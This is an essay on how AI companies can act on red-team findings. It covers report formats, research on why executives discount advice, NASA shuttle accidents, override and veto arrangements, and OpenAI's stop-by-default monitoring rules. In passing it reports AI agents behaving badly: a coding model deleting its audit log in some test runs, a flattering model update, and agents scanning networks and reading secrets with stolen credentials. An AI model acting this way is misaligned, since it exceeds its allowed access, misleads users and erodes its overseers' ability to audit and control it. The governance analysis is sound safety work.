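| How often | Three of eight testers noticed this without prompting. We have not counted replies |
| How sure we are | About 80% sure that the model has changed in this way, and about 50% sure that the change could harm people. Our evaluations don't measure it, and users may like being flattered |
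| Who is exposed | Everyone who talks to the model, and especially people who ask it for advice when they are ill or upset |
| What would prove us wrong | We give both models the same 100 messages from people who are mistaken or about to do something rash. Judges who don't know which model is which pick the more flattering reply. If they pick the update fewer than 60 times, we withdraw the warning |
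| Decision needed | Delay the release by two working days for this comparison |
| By when | 5 p.m. on Wednesday, before the release begins |
| If nobody replies | The release waits until somebody does |

The proposed comparison is small but would probably show whether the update is more flattering. If the two models were equally flattering, there would be only about a 3% chance of the judges picking the update 60 or more times out of 100. If the update gave the more flattering reply to 70% of the messages, that chance would be about 99%.

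The warning also changes the choice that OpenAI faced. OpenAI describes choosing between the testers' impressions and a set of good results, and people are reluctant to cancel a popular update because of an impression. In this warning, the testers ask only for two days to check their impressions. OpenAI watched the new model go wrong in public for about that long before it began to reverse the release.

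This warning is much easier to write now that everybody knows what was wrong with the model. The real testers might have spent their extra hour on its tone and style, and reported a finding that executives would have been right to overrule.

### Warnings without numbers

A company that insists on numbers may miss its earliest warnings, because a tester who has only a bad feeling may keep quiet rather than hand in an incomplete form. That feeling may be the only sign of a problem nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so its testers could not have reported a score for it.

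NASA had already seen an example of this in January 1986. The night before the shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, recalls in an account at the Online Ethics Center that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He replied that he couldn't, because he had no data beyond what he had already presented. Challenger broke apart soon after launch and its crew died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people deciding had known all the facts.

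Tufte later criticised how the Challenger engineers presented their evidence. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) replies that he did not establish what the engineers knew, or could have known, at the time. A convincing chart is easier to draw after an accident than before it.

The Columbia board wrote that the engineers should have given management a range of uncertainty in numbers, and that management should have demanded one. Even a very wide range can be useful. Ham would have learned more from "Anywhere from a few damaged tiles to the loss of the shuttle, and we can't narrow it down without photographs" than from any of the team's calculations. The engineers had plenty of numbers, but many came from a model they were using far outside the conditions that anyone had checked, and the precise figures probably made the danger look better understood than it was.

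The objection justifies making the failure rate optional, but not dropping the format. "Not counted" should be an acceptable answer, and a tester with only a hunch should be able to send in two lines, one saying what seemed wrong and one asking for someone's time to look into it. An executive who wants a number should provide what the testers need to get it, such as staff, computing power or a few days' delay. Columbia's managers asked for proof but turned down requests for the photographs that might have provided it.

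False alarms are a more serious problem, because a nervous tester could hold up every release. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, and it may not know. A company could record testers' hunches before each release and how the model behaved afterward. After a few dozen releases, it could start to replace the invented 80% and 20% with its own figures, which would give an executive some idea of how seriously to take the next hunch.

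### Handing it over

Even a well-written finding can lose its force when someone who didn't do the testing presents it. At the January 24 meeting on Columbia, Ham checked her understanding by asking Don McCormack, the manager giving the summary, whether no burn-through meant that the shuttle would only need some new tiles. He said it did. But McCormack was passing on what the engineers had told him an hour earlier, without their slides. An executive should repeat the finding back to someone who did the testing and can correct any misunderstanding.

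That person should also see the minutes before anyone signs them. The minutes of the January 24 meeting, which Ham and a colleague signed, did not mention the foam, so anyone who missed the meeting and read them later would not have learned that the foam was discussed.

Good news also tends to reach more people than bad news. Robert Daugherty, an engineer at another NASA centre, worried that the heat might burst the shuttle's tyres and arranged simulated landings with two of them flat. He sent his favourable results to a wide group of engineers, including the damage team, but showed the worst ones only to his managers and a few others. Red teams can avoid this by choosing a list of recipients before they know a test's results, then sending all the results to everyone on it.

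The executive's answer also has to reach the testers. Columbia's engineers took the cancellation of the photographs as a refusal of their own request, though Ham was partly responding to earlier requests. They considered adding a slide to their briefing to ask again, but decided against it. According to notes the board obtained, one of Ham's reasons was that NASA could do nothing about any damage the pictures showed. If she had written that to Rocha, he could have pointed her to the list of options in his email from the day before.

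## Allowing for how far people discount what others found

An executive can understand a finding perfectly well and still believe only part of it. Psychologists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly with one kind of experiment. A participant estimates a number, sees somebody else's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

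It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it and 0.5 for someone who goes halfway.

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) includes a sample question in which a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and learns that somebody else guessed 1830. If the student settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the other guess. That gives the advice a weight of about 0.27, the average in Yaniv's first experiment. Going halfway would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the actual date of 1869. Averaging often helps because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel.

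### An executive at 2% and a red team at 20%

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will cause serious harm. The red team says 20%, and the company has agreed to stop at 10%. An executive who gives the red team a weight of 0.3 ends at

2% + 0.3 × (20% − 2%) = 7.4%

and ships the model. Stopping would take a weight of at least (10 − 2)/(20 − 2), or about 0.44.

Most people in these experiments give advice less weight than that. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured that weight in three studies and, in a fourth, how much people would pay for advice. Participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. The researchers attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not being able to see the adviser's.

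For his 2004 paper, Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events and paid them a bonus for accuracy. They got advice from other students who were about as accurate as they were. With hindsight, the best average weight to put on the advice would have been 0.44 (by coincidence, the figure in the example), but the students gave it 0.27. The half who knew more history gave it only 0.20. In a second experiment, better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advisers' estimates that were close to their own and 0.17 to distant ones.

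*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when experimenters made the adviser sound unreliable, 0.37 when they gave no hint either way, and 0.48 when they made the adviser sound especially good. The true average may be lower, because some results with small weights appear to be missing from the published studies.

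| Whose weight the executive applies | Weight | Where the executive ends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaniv's better-informed students, given distant advice | 0.17 | 5.1% | Ship |
| Yaniv's students in the first experiment | 0.27 | 6.9% | Ship |
| The average found by Bailey and colleagues | 0.39 | 9.0% | Ship |
| The same, for advisers who sounded especially good | 0.48 | 10.6% | Stop |

Individual answers varied a lot around these averages. In Yaniv's first experiment, 58% of the answers had a weight of about 0.3 or less, and 22% had one of about 0.7 or more. If executives behaved like those students, between 22% and 42% of them would stop the launch. Most would ship, but a company could not predict from the average what any particular executive would do.

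It is unclear whether executives would listen more or less than students. Bailey and colleagues found that when people knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with one correct answer and 0.55 on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. The chance that a model will cause serious harm is an uncertain forecast, and at 0.55 the executive would stop. But an executive usually knows the product well and has just heard a number ten times their own, which is closer to the situation in which Yaniv's students listened least. The executive also has a launch to protect, which the students did not, and this may make them listen less.

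Yaniv calculated that giving more weight to advice would have reduced his students' errors by only another 3 to 6%. He concluded that hearing a second opinion matters more than weighing it exactly right. That is less reassuring for someone deciding on a release than for someone estimating a date, because the difference between 9% and 11% determines whether the model ships.

### Power and insecurity

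*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still had jobs. Respondents rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how open they were to advice. Colleagues rated those with more power as slightly less open to advice. Each extra point on a six-point scale of power went with a rating 0.05 points lower.

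The same researchers ran an experiment with 254 adults, who estimated the value of coins in jars. Some first wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone then saw the right answers, presented as another person's estimates. Those who had written about having power gave these estimates a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. The people who felt powerful were more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

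In the example, an executive who gives others' findings a weight of 0.19 ends up at 5.4%, and one who gives them a weight of 0.28 ends up at 7.0%. Both ship, so although power makes the problem worse, a company can't solve it by finding a humbler executive. Years in charge may also affect a chief executive more than two minutes of writing would, but no experiment here tested that.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported a much larger effect. In one of their experiments, students who had written about having power gave advice a weight of 0.14, while those who had written about lacking power gave it 0.63. The powerful students also discounted experienced and inexperienced advisers about equally, apparently because they felt they were competing with the experts. If that were true of executives, a red team's good reputation would do little to make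 them give its findings more weight.

The paper on power needs more caution than the others. Harvard ended Francesca Gino's employment in May 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades*. Gino denies any misconduct, as Byrne (2025) reported in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*. The paper on power was not one of the four, but Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's colleagues recorded who had collected their data, lists her as involved in data collection for all four of the paper's experiments. The site includes no judgments about whether any paper is sound. See and colleagues used a similar writing exercise, without Gino's involvement, and found gaps of 0.09 and 0.06, compared with 0.49 in the paper on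 power, so their estimates are safer to use.

Too little confidence can also stop managers from listening. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found that managers who doubted their own ability asked employees for less input, and that their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers led some participants to doubt themselves as managers. Those participants thought worse of an employee who raised a concern and were less willing to act on it. Embarrassing an executive in front of colleagues is therefore a poor way to deal with overconfidence. A tester will probably do better by raising a serious finding in private first, as long as it also goes on the record.

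### When nothing went wrong last time

The weight needed to stop also depends on the executive's starting estimate. It is 0.33 if the executive starts at 5% and 0.47 at 1%. An executive who has ignored several warnings and seen no harm follow may start lower each time.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people rated a space mission manager who was saved by luck more highly than one who made the same decisions and failed. In another task, people decided whether to drive a rover through a storm on Mars. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged took more risks, although everyone faced the same odds of damage in the storm ahead.

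This happened at NASA with the foam that hit Columbia. Foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it mainly as something to repair between flights.

A history of launches without serious harm is still evidence, and an executive can calculate how strong it is. If launches like this one carry a 20% risk of serious harm, as the red team estimates, three in a row will pass without it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the risk is 2%, as the executive believes, they will do so about 94% of the time. Three such launches therefore favour the executive's estimate by less than two to one. Ten would favour it by more than seven to one, and the red team ought then to reconsider its own. This assumes that the launches were alike. If each new model is more capable than the one before, the record of earlier models is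 weaker evidence.

The company should also record what stopped each near miss from becoming an accident. If a monitor caught the model deleting an audit log and restored the log, the executive has a reason to trust the monitor. But if nobody happened to need the deleted log, the executive has learned very little about how the next near miss will end.

### Ideas from outside

Engineers call the habit of dismissing other people's work "not invented here" syndrome. Katz and Allen (1982) studied 50 research and development groups at one large company. Performance rose at first with the average time members had spent together, then declined noticeably after about five years. Members of long-standing groups also talked less with people outside the group who could have helped them.

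That fits the idea of a team that stops listening, but Katz and Allen did not test whether people preferred the same idea from one source over another. Old groups may have had duller projects, or outsiders may have lost interest in them. Szulanski's finding that motivation mattered little is another reason for doubt.

Managers sometimes value competitors' ideas more than those of their own colleagues, as *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) describes. Learning from a colleague can mean conceding status to a rival for promotion. Colleagues' ideas are also easier to inspect, so their flaws are easier to see.

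An AI company can't assume that its executives will trust an internal red team more than an outside one, or the reverse. It could easily test this by removing the team's name from some findings before an executive first reads them, then comparing the executive's reactions to named and unnamed findings. The executive should learn the name before deciding what to do, since findings from a team with a good record deserve more weight.

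### What a company can do about it

**A company can record the executive's estimate before sharing the finding.** It can then calculate how much weight the executive gave the finding, and an executive who moved from 2% to 9% can't claim to have thought 9% all along. But writing down 2% may make the executive more reluctant to move from it. Yaniv et al. (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as an orange, using other people's estimates. Participants who could not see which food it was, and so had no opinion of their own, made better use of those estimates than participants who could. A company could therefore record first estimates for some findings, to measure how far its executives move, and skip this step for others.

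Asking a second team may move the executive less than one would expect. Yaniv et al. report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If that total is 0.3 and both teams say 20%, an executive who started at 2% still ends at 7.4%. People also tend to discount dissenters, as Yaniv (2006) notes in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, so if the product, legal and security teams all say 3%, the red team's 20% will look like the mistake. A second team is more useful for finding out whether the first one is right.

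**Keeping a published record of forecasts could bring how good an adviser seems closer to how accurate their advice is.** Of the influences on weight that Bailey and colleagues found, how good the adviser seemed was the strongest, while the accuracy of the advice had no separate effect. In the example, replacing an adviser of unknown quality with one who seems especially good moves the executive from 8.7% to 10.6%, just enough to stop the launch.

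Serious harm happens too rarely for forecasts of it to be scored, and if the company stops a launch, nobody learns what would have happened. The red team should therefore also forecast events that can be checked within weeks, such as whether outsiders will find a way past a safeguard in the first month. Suppose it gives 40 such events a 20% chance each, and the executive gives each of them 2%. If the executive is right, the chance that three or more will happen is about 5%. If the red team is right, it is about 99%. A company can learn within a year or so whose low estimates to trust, at least on questions of that kind. But Yaniv and Kleinberger found that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain, so the team should show its whole record to keep executives from judging it by one memorable false alarm.

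**The company can combine the estimates by a fixed rule.** A simple average of 2% and 20% is 11%, and the company stops. In another experiment by See and colleagues, students estimated university tuition fees using real advice from other students. Those who had written about lacking power were wrong by $8,748 on average. Always averaging their own guess with the adviser's would have reduced the average error to $8,250.

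But the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Some forecasters average odds instead of percentages. Odds of 1 to 49 (2%) and 1 to 4 (20%) then combine to 1 to 14 (6.7%), because 14 is the square root of 49 × 4, and the company ships. Neither rule is always right, so the company has to choose one when it sets the stopping level, before it knows the estimates.

People can also game the rule for combining estimates. Under simple averaging, a tester who wants to stop the launch can write 40% instead of 20%. If the company averages odds, an executive who writes 0% brings the combined chance to zero whatever the testers think. Ruling out 0% and 100%, keeping estimates sealed until everyone has written one, and scoring forecasts afterwards would all make this harder.

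A fixed rule seems the best of these remedies for the hardest cases because it does not depend on how easily the executive is persuaded, though no one has tested it on executives deciding about AI models. The company can treat the rule's result like any other trigger.

Some smaller changes take very little effort. In six experiments with 3,411 people, Milyavsky and Gvili, in *Advice taking vs combining opinions*, found that participants gave more weight to an estimate labelled as advice than to one labelled as an opinion. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, found that people follow advisers more if the advisers have first shown trust in them. Both changes would also make a mistaken finding more persuasive. It may be better to ask executives what someone else, such as the safety chief at another company, would estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *When guessing what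 another person would say is better*, found that taking another person's perspective reduced discounting and made people more accurate.

### When the executive is right to discount

A weight of 0.5 is sensible when both people are equally well informed. More generally, suppose that the executive's estimate has a typical random error *E*, the red team's has a typical random error *A*, the two errors are unrelated, and the red team also exaggerates by an average of *B*. The most accurate combination gives the red team a weight of

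*E*² / (*E*² + *A*² + *B*²).

If the red team doesn't exaggerate and the executive's errors are typically twice as large as the red team's, the right weight on the red team's estimate is 0.8, so the executive should end at 16.4% and stop. If the executive's errors, the red team's errors and the red team's exaggeration are all typically the same size, the right weight is a third, so the executive should end at 8% and ship.

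Red teams may well exaggerate, since finding problems is their job and a frightening result gets attention. If the company knows how much they exaggerate, it should correct for that instead of listening to them less. If a team's warnings come true half as often as it predicts, the executive should read its 20% estimate as 10% and take that seriously. The formula also assumes that the executive is unbiased, which is doubtful for someone who has promised a launch date.

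*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. Participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but in ordinary life people who trust too readily can get badly hurt. That is a better reason to discount advice from a stranger than from a colleague whose past work the executive can check.

Agreement between two teams can also deserve less weight than it seems to if their errors are correlated. When both teams' errors have the same variance and a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates multiplies the variance of the error (its average squared size, if neither team is biased) by (1 + *r*)/2. This halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated but reduces it by only a tenth if *r* is 0.8, in which case the second team adds little.

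This could easily happen with the coding model that deleted its audit log. If the second team borrows the first team's instructions and those instructions are unrealistic, both will report deletions that no customer would see. Both teams could also wrongly conclude that the model is safe if they use the same weak method to draw out its abilities. The company should have the second team design its own tests before it reads the first team's report.

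## Deciding who may overrule a finding

If the executive's and the red team's estimates of 2% and 20% average 11%, a company that has agreed to stop at 10% should stop. The executive may still want to launch, and may be right. So the company needs to decide in advance who can set the rule aside, what that person must write down, and what happens if nobody acts. The last case is easy to forget, but a launch usually has a date, so it will go ahead unless someone stops it.

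### Four ways to divide the decision

The coding model due for release on Thursday deleted its audit log in 4 of 50 runs. The company could handle this finding in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who has to act | What the company records | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The testers, who have to persuade the executive | Nothing, unless someone chooses to | The model goes out |
| Comply or explain | The executive, who has to follow the finding or give a reason for not doing so | The reason and the executive's name | The model goes out, but the missing explanation shows that the executive broke the rule |
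| Safety veto | The head of safety, who has to say no | The veto, if there is one | The model goes out |
| Default stop | Someone with authority to lift the stop | Who lifted it and why | The model stays where it is |

A veto works only if the person who holds it speaks up. If the head of safety is on a plane the night before a release, the model goes out, just as it would if the red team could only advise. A company can avoid this by requiring the head of safety's signature before any release, which turns the veto into a default stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where somebody asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if the person who objects hasn't convinced the others.

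The comply-or-explain rule and the default stop both let an executive openly release a model despite a finding, and a determined executive will do so under either. But if the executive hasn't read the finding, only the default stop prevents the release.

### How NASA overrules its own engineers

NASA's managers turned down their engineers' requests for photographs of Columbia's wing. The board that investigated the accident later recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

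At NASA, managers run their programmes, but engineers, safety officers and doctors outside the programme's chain of command hold technical authority. A manager can formally accept a serious remaining risk only with their agreement. If people could be hurt, those who would take the risk, such as the astronauts, must also consent.

NASA also lets someone who disagrees with a decision either support it anyway or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and what each recommends, and take it to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. The engineers' doubts about Columbia disappeared from each new summary, which is less likely to happen in a formal dissent because the objectors help write the document.

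In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on parts of its fuel tank could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but didn't try to block the launch, since the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

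This is close to what an override should look like. Everyone knew who had objected and who had overruled them, and the crew had a refuge if Griffin was wrong. The case also shows that NASA's technical authorities can hold up a programme manager but not the administrator.

There is little direct evidence that the reforms made the shuttle safer. It flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. But it had lost two crews in 113 flights before that, and at the same rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is

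(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

So even if nothing had improved, the shuttle would have had about a two in three chance of the same record. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and nobody can separate the effects of those changes from that of the new authority.

An AI company often has something like Discovery's rescue plan, because it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them or someone has stolen them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over an irreversible decision means being able to prevent it. It would make sense to let one executive override a finding about a model the company can withdraw, and to require a second signature, from someone outside the product team, for anything it can't undo.

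### Bank models and company audits

Banks use quantitative models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and American regulators have long wanted someone inside the bank to question those models. The current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 version on April 17. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

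Most red teams at AI companies probably have the expertise. Their standing is harder to judge from an organisation chart, so a company could check whether anything changed the last few times its red team objected.

The guidance also allows a kind of override. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before anyone has validated it, but should then tell the people affected about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance doesn't specify who in the bank may approve this exception. An AI company could similarly launch the coding model to a few customers, or without permission to delete files, while the testers finish their work.

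The regulators' revised guidance on banks' models is a weaker precedent than AI companies might like. The Federal Reserve says it won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though it can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast, so it wouldn't cover a bank's own chatbot or the company that built it. The regulators based the revision on 15 years of supervision and comments from the industry, and they cite no comparison of banks that challenged their models well with banks that did not.

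Internal auditors have a narrower duty. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards, a chief auditor who believes that managers have accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates must raise the matter with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve it, with the board. The auditor is not responsible for resolving the risk and has no power to stop anything.

A chief auditor's duty to report to the board is useful because it leaves the auditor no choice. A tester who goes over an executive's head usually has to decide whether the problem is worth damaging a relationship, and colleagues may see the move as a personal attack. A chief auditor can say that the standards require it. An AI company could similarly require its head of safety to report every override of a serious finding to the board, even those the head of safety agrees with. No one seems to have tested whether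 the auditors' duty changes what managers decide. A report to the board can also easily arrive after the launch.

### A risk assessment that changed on its way up

These arrangements all assume that the person with authority sees the finding the testers wrote. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that staff who reviewed Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, had written a risk assessment saying it was not ready because it could cause harm. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, a manager altered the assessment before it went to senior leaders. Google then opened Bard to the public in March 2023, calling it an experiment.

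Google replied that the manager had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders. Those leaders then decided that a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate.

In both accounts, someone between the reviewers and the leaders changed the assessment, but the accounts conflict on whether the change made it milder. Comparing the two versions of the assessment would probably settle this, but Google has not published them. If the manager removed a recommendation not to launch, the manager in effect overruled the finding before the people entitled to do so had read it, and the document they received would not have shown the removal.

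Google can fairly say that the manager's job was to exercise judgement and that reviewers sometimes get things wrong, but the manager could have exercised that judgement in a covering note. A company can avoid this dispute by letting managers comment on a finding but not edit it, and by sending the testers a copy of whatever executives receive.

### What OpenAI has changed since July 2026

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules for releases, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI Leadership decides. This arrangement is close to advice only, with a better record. Since July 2026, the company's changes have mostly concerned training and testing, where it has moved towards stopping by default.

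Staff can be paged about a severe alert at any hour and may end the experiment themselves. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, an unanswered page did not yet stop an evaluation, but OpenAI was building a system to do that.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and OpenAI wants something approaching one before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including heads of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody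 acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

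| Situation | Who can stop the work | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A severe alert in training or testing | The staff who get the page | Automatic shutdown of evaluations, which OpenAI was still building in August |
| A priority alert in a large training run | The staff who get the alert | The run pauses |
| A model in training reaches the internet | The monitoring system | The work stops |
| A large training run needs approval | Any one of the senior reviewers | The guidelines require a review before the run goes ahead |
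| Work is due to restart after a stop | OpenAI has promised to clarify this | Unclear |

The 30-minute rule requires OpenAI's staff to pause unless they can show that the danger isn't real, whereas Columbia's engineers had to show that the danger was real before anyone would look into it.

Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on what the agents can do in that time. On July 19, a security alert came in at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of detecting a problem, so the two limits together allow about an hour. A pause at 13:03 would have come an hour and 40 minutes before that theft. This assumes OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe, which is uncertain because it began as a report of unusual activity by some internal accounts.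 It also assumes future agents will not work much faster. OpenAI can now stop a model within 35 seconds, but people may take up to 30 minutes to decide whether to do so.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. On June 27, responders found agents that were scanning OpenAI's network. The new rule would have required a pause if "false" means only that the activity did not happen. But if an alert also counts as false when the activity turns out to be part of a test, the same responders could have cleared it and carried on. OpenAI could close this gap by specifying in writing that an alert is false only if the activity did not occur or someone had authorised it beforehand.

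OpenAI's training veto is unusual because the head of safety can use it without persuading the other reviewers. But most of the reviewers named in the guidelines run research. If the head of safety has also reported to a research manager since the July merger, the veto may not meet the Federal Reserve's independence condition. The company tries to balance this by holding each run's senior leader accountable for its safety case and any incident, and by counting that in the leader's performance review.

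Restarting a test needs as much care as stopping one. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 before the leaders in charge knew about the agents' message board. It has not named anyone who can approve a restart under its new rules, or published what that person must check. At a minimum, whoever approves a restart should ask everyone who handled an earlier alert about the same system whether the repair deals with what they saw.

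### When a delay is worth its cost

An executive who wants to override a finding may do some arithmetic first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will cause $400 million of harm. The expected loss is

0.05 × $400 million = $20 million.

Delaying the launch to fix the problem would cost $10 million. It would also halve the risk, which would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so the delay would break even. On these figures, an executive could reasonably launch without the fix.

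But the $400 million may include only what the company would lose, such as refunds, legal costs and customers who leave. Suppose that people outside the company would lose another $1,200 million and never get it back. Halving the risk then saves

0.025 × $1,600 million = $40 million,

four times what the delay costs. The company's accounts would still show that it broke even.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed 5% risk. An executive who believes the risk is 2% will expect the delay to save $4 million, while a red team that believes it is 20% will expect it to save $40 million. Each would find that the calculation clearly supports their existing view. If they disagree mainly about the risk, the executive shouldn't present the calculation as a reason to overrule the red team. The average of their estimates, 11%, gives an expected saving of $22 million, which favours the delay.

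The $10 million estimate for the cost of delay may also be wrong. If $6 million of it is income that would arrive a month late rather than be lost, the delay would cost about $4 million. But if the delay lets a competitor win customers permanently, the cost could be more than $10 million.

Expected loss also treats a 5% chance of losing $400 million as equivalent to a certain bill for $20 million. They are very different for a company with $300 million in the bank. If it takes the same gamble on ten launches, the chance of at least one disaster is

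1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Halving the risk of each launch lowers this to about 22%. A company that could not survive one such loss should be willing to pay more than $10 million for that reduction, even though each launch looks like an even bet.

Some harms, such as deaths, shouldn't be added up with other losses without a good deal of argument about how to value them. NASA requires astronauts to consent to a risk, but nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. An executive has the company's authority to accept risks to the company, but has no such authority from outsiders. When most of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, the person who approves the override should at least gain nothing from launching on time, and should have an estimate of that harm.

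### What the executive signs

A record of an override can be short. This one, for the coding model, is invented:

> I am releasing the coding model on Thursday with permission to delete files. The red team found that it deleted the audit log in 4 of 50 runs, and I have read their report. Only 12 customers will have access, and all of them keep a second copy of their logs. If I am wrong, they could lose work and be unable to find out why. This decision ends in 30 days, or as soon as the model deletes a customer's log.

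The executive adds a name, a date and a time. The testers get a copy before the launch because they may know something that undermines the reason, for instance that two of the 12 customers keep their second copy where the model can delete it.

The expiry date matters because people forget exceptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent in a company should have a named owner and a date when it stops unless someone renews it, and the same rule would suit overrides. A new decision after 30 days also lets the executive change course without having to admit a mistake.

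They also want a company to write its record before it acts. An objection logged afterwards shows that someone objected, but not that the objection could have changed anything. If something goes wrong, they want reviewers to ask whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A reasonable override that turned out badly should pass this review. Otherwise executives will learn to avoid every risk, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

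No experiment shows that signing such a record would make an executive at an AI company more careful. Signing could make some executives more stubborn, since they would have committed themselves in writing. The better argument for a signature is that it removes the kind of doubt that remains about who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27.

### False alarms

Any rule that stops work by default will sometimes halt safe work. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how long each stop lasts. Suppose a training run sets off ten severe alerts a week, all harmless, and staff fail to clear four of them within 30 minutes. If each of those four leads to a three-hour pause, the run loses 12 of the week's 168 hours, or about 7%. The loss matters, but it is smaller than the roughly 20% in extra computing power that OpenAI already uses for monitoring. If the company took three days to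 lift each stop, it would lose the whole week. A company can therefore keep a sensitive alarm if someone competent can lift stops quickly.

False alarms can also make responders less careful, which is harder to see. An engineer who calls an alert false can end the phone call and let the run continue, while one who pauses the run has to explain the decision to researchers who have lost an afternoon. After 50 harmless alerts, a tired engineer will be tempted to clear the next one without looking closely. The company can make the two choices more equal by asking for a written reason either way and having someone else recheck a few of the cleared alerts each week.

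In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) raises a deeper objection to stops that a company can lift with a good argument. In the scheme he discusses, outside auditors judge the company's safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the judgements will be unprincipled and the pressure to continue will be large. The company may then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval.

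This applies more strongly to OpenAI's reviewers, who work for the company. It applies less to stops triggered by an observable event, because whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact. Westover also compares blocking only dangerous releases to braking at the edge of a cliff. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by also covering training, though reviewing each run would not stop thieves from stealing a company's research methods, which also worries him. His argument seems a good reason to rely on simple triggers where possible and to treat an approved safety case as an opinion, but it doesn't justify going back to advice alone, which would let the company continue without making any argument.

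### Vetoes that nobody uses

Outsiders cannot tell why a head of safety has never blocked a launch. There may have been no need to, perhaps because product teams fix problems when they know that a veto is possible. Or everyone may know that using the veto would end the head of safety's career.

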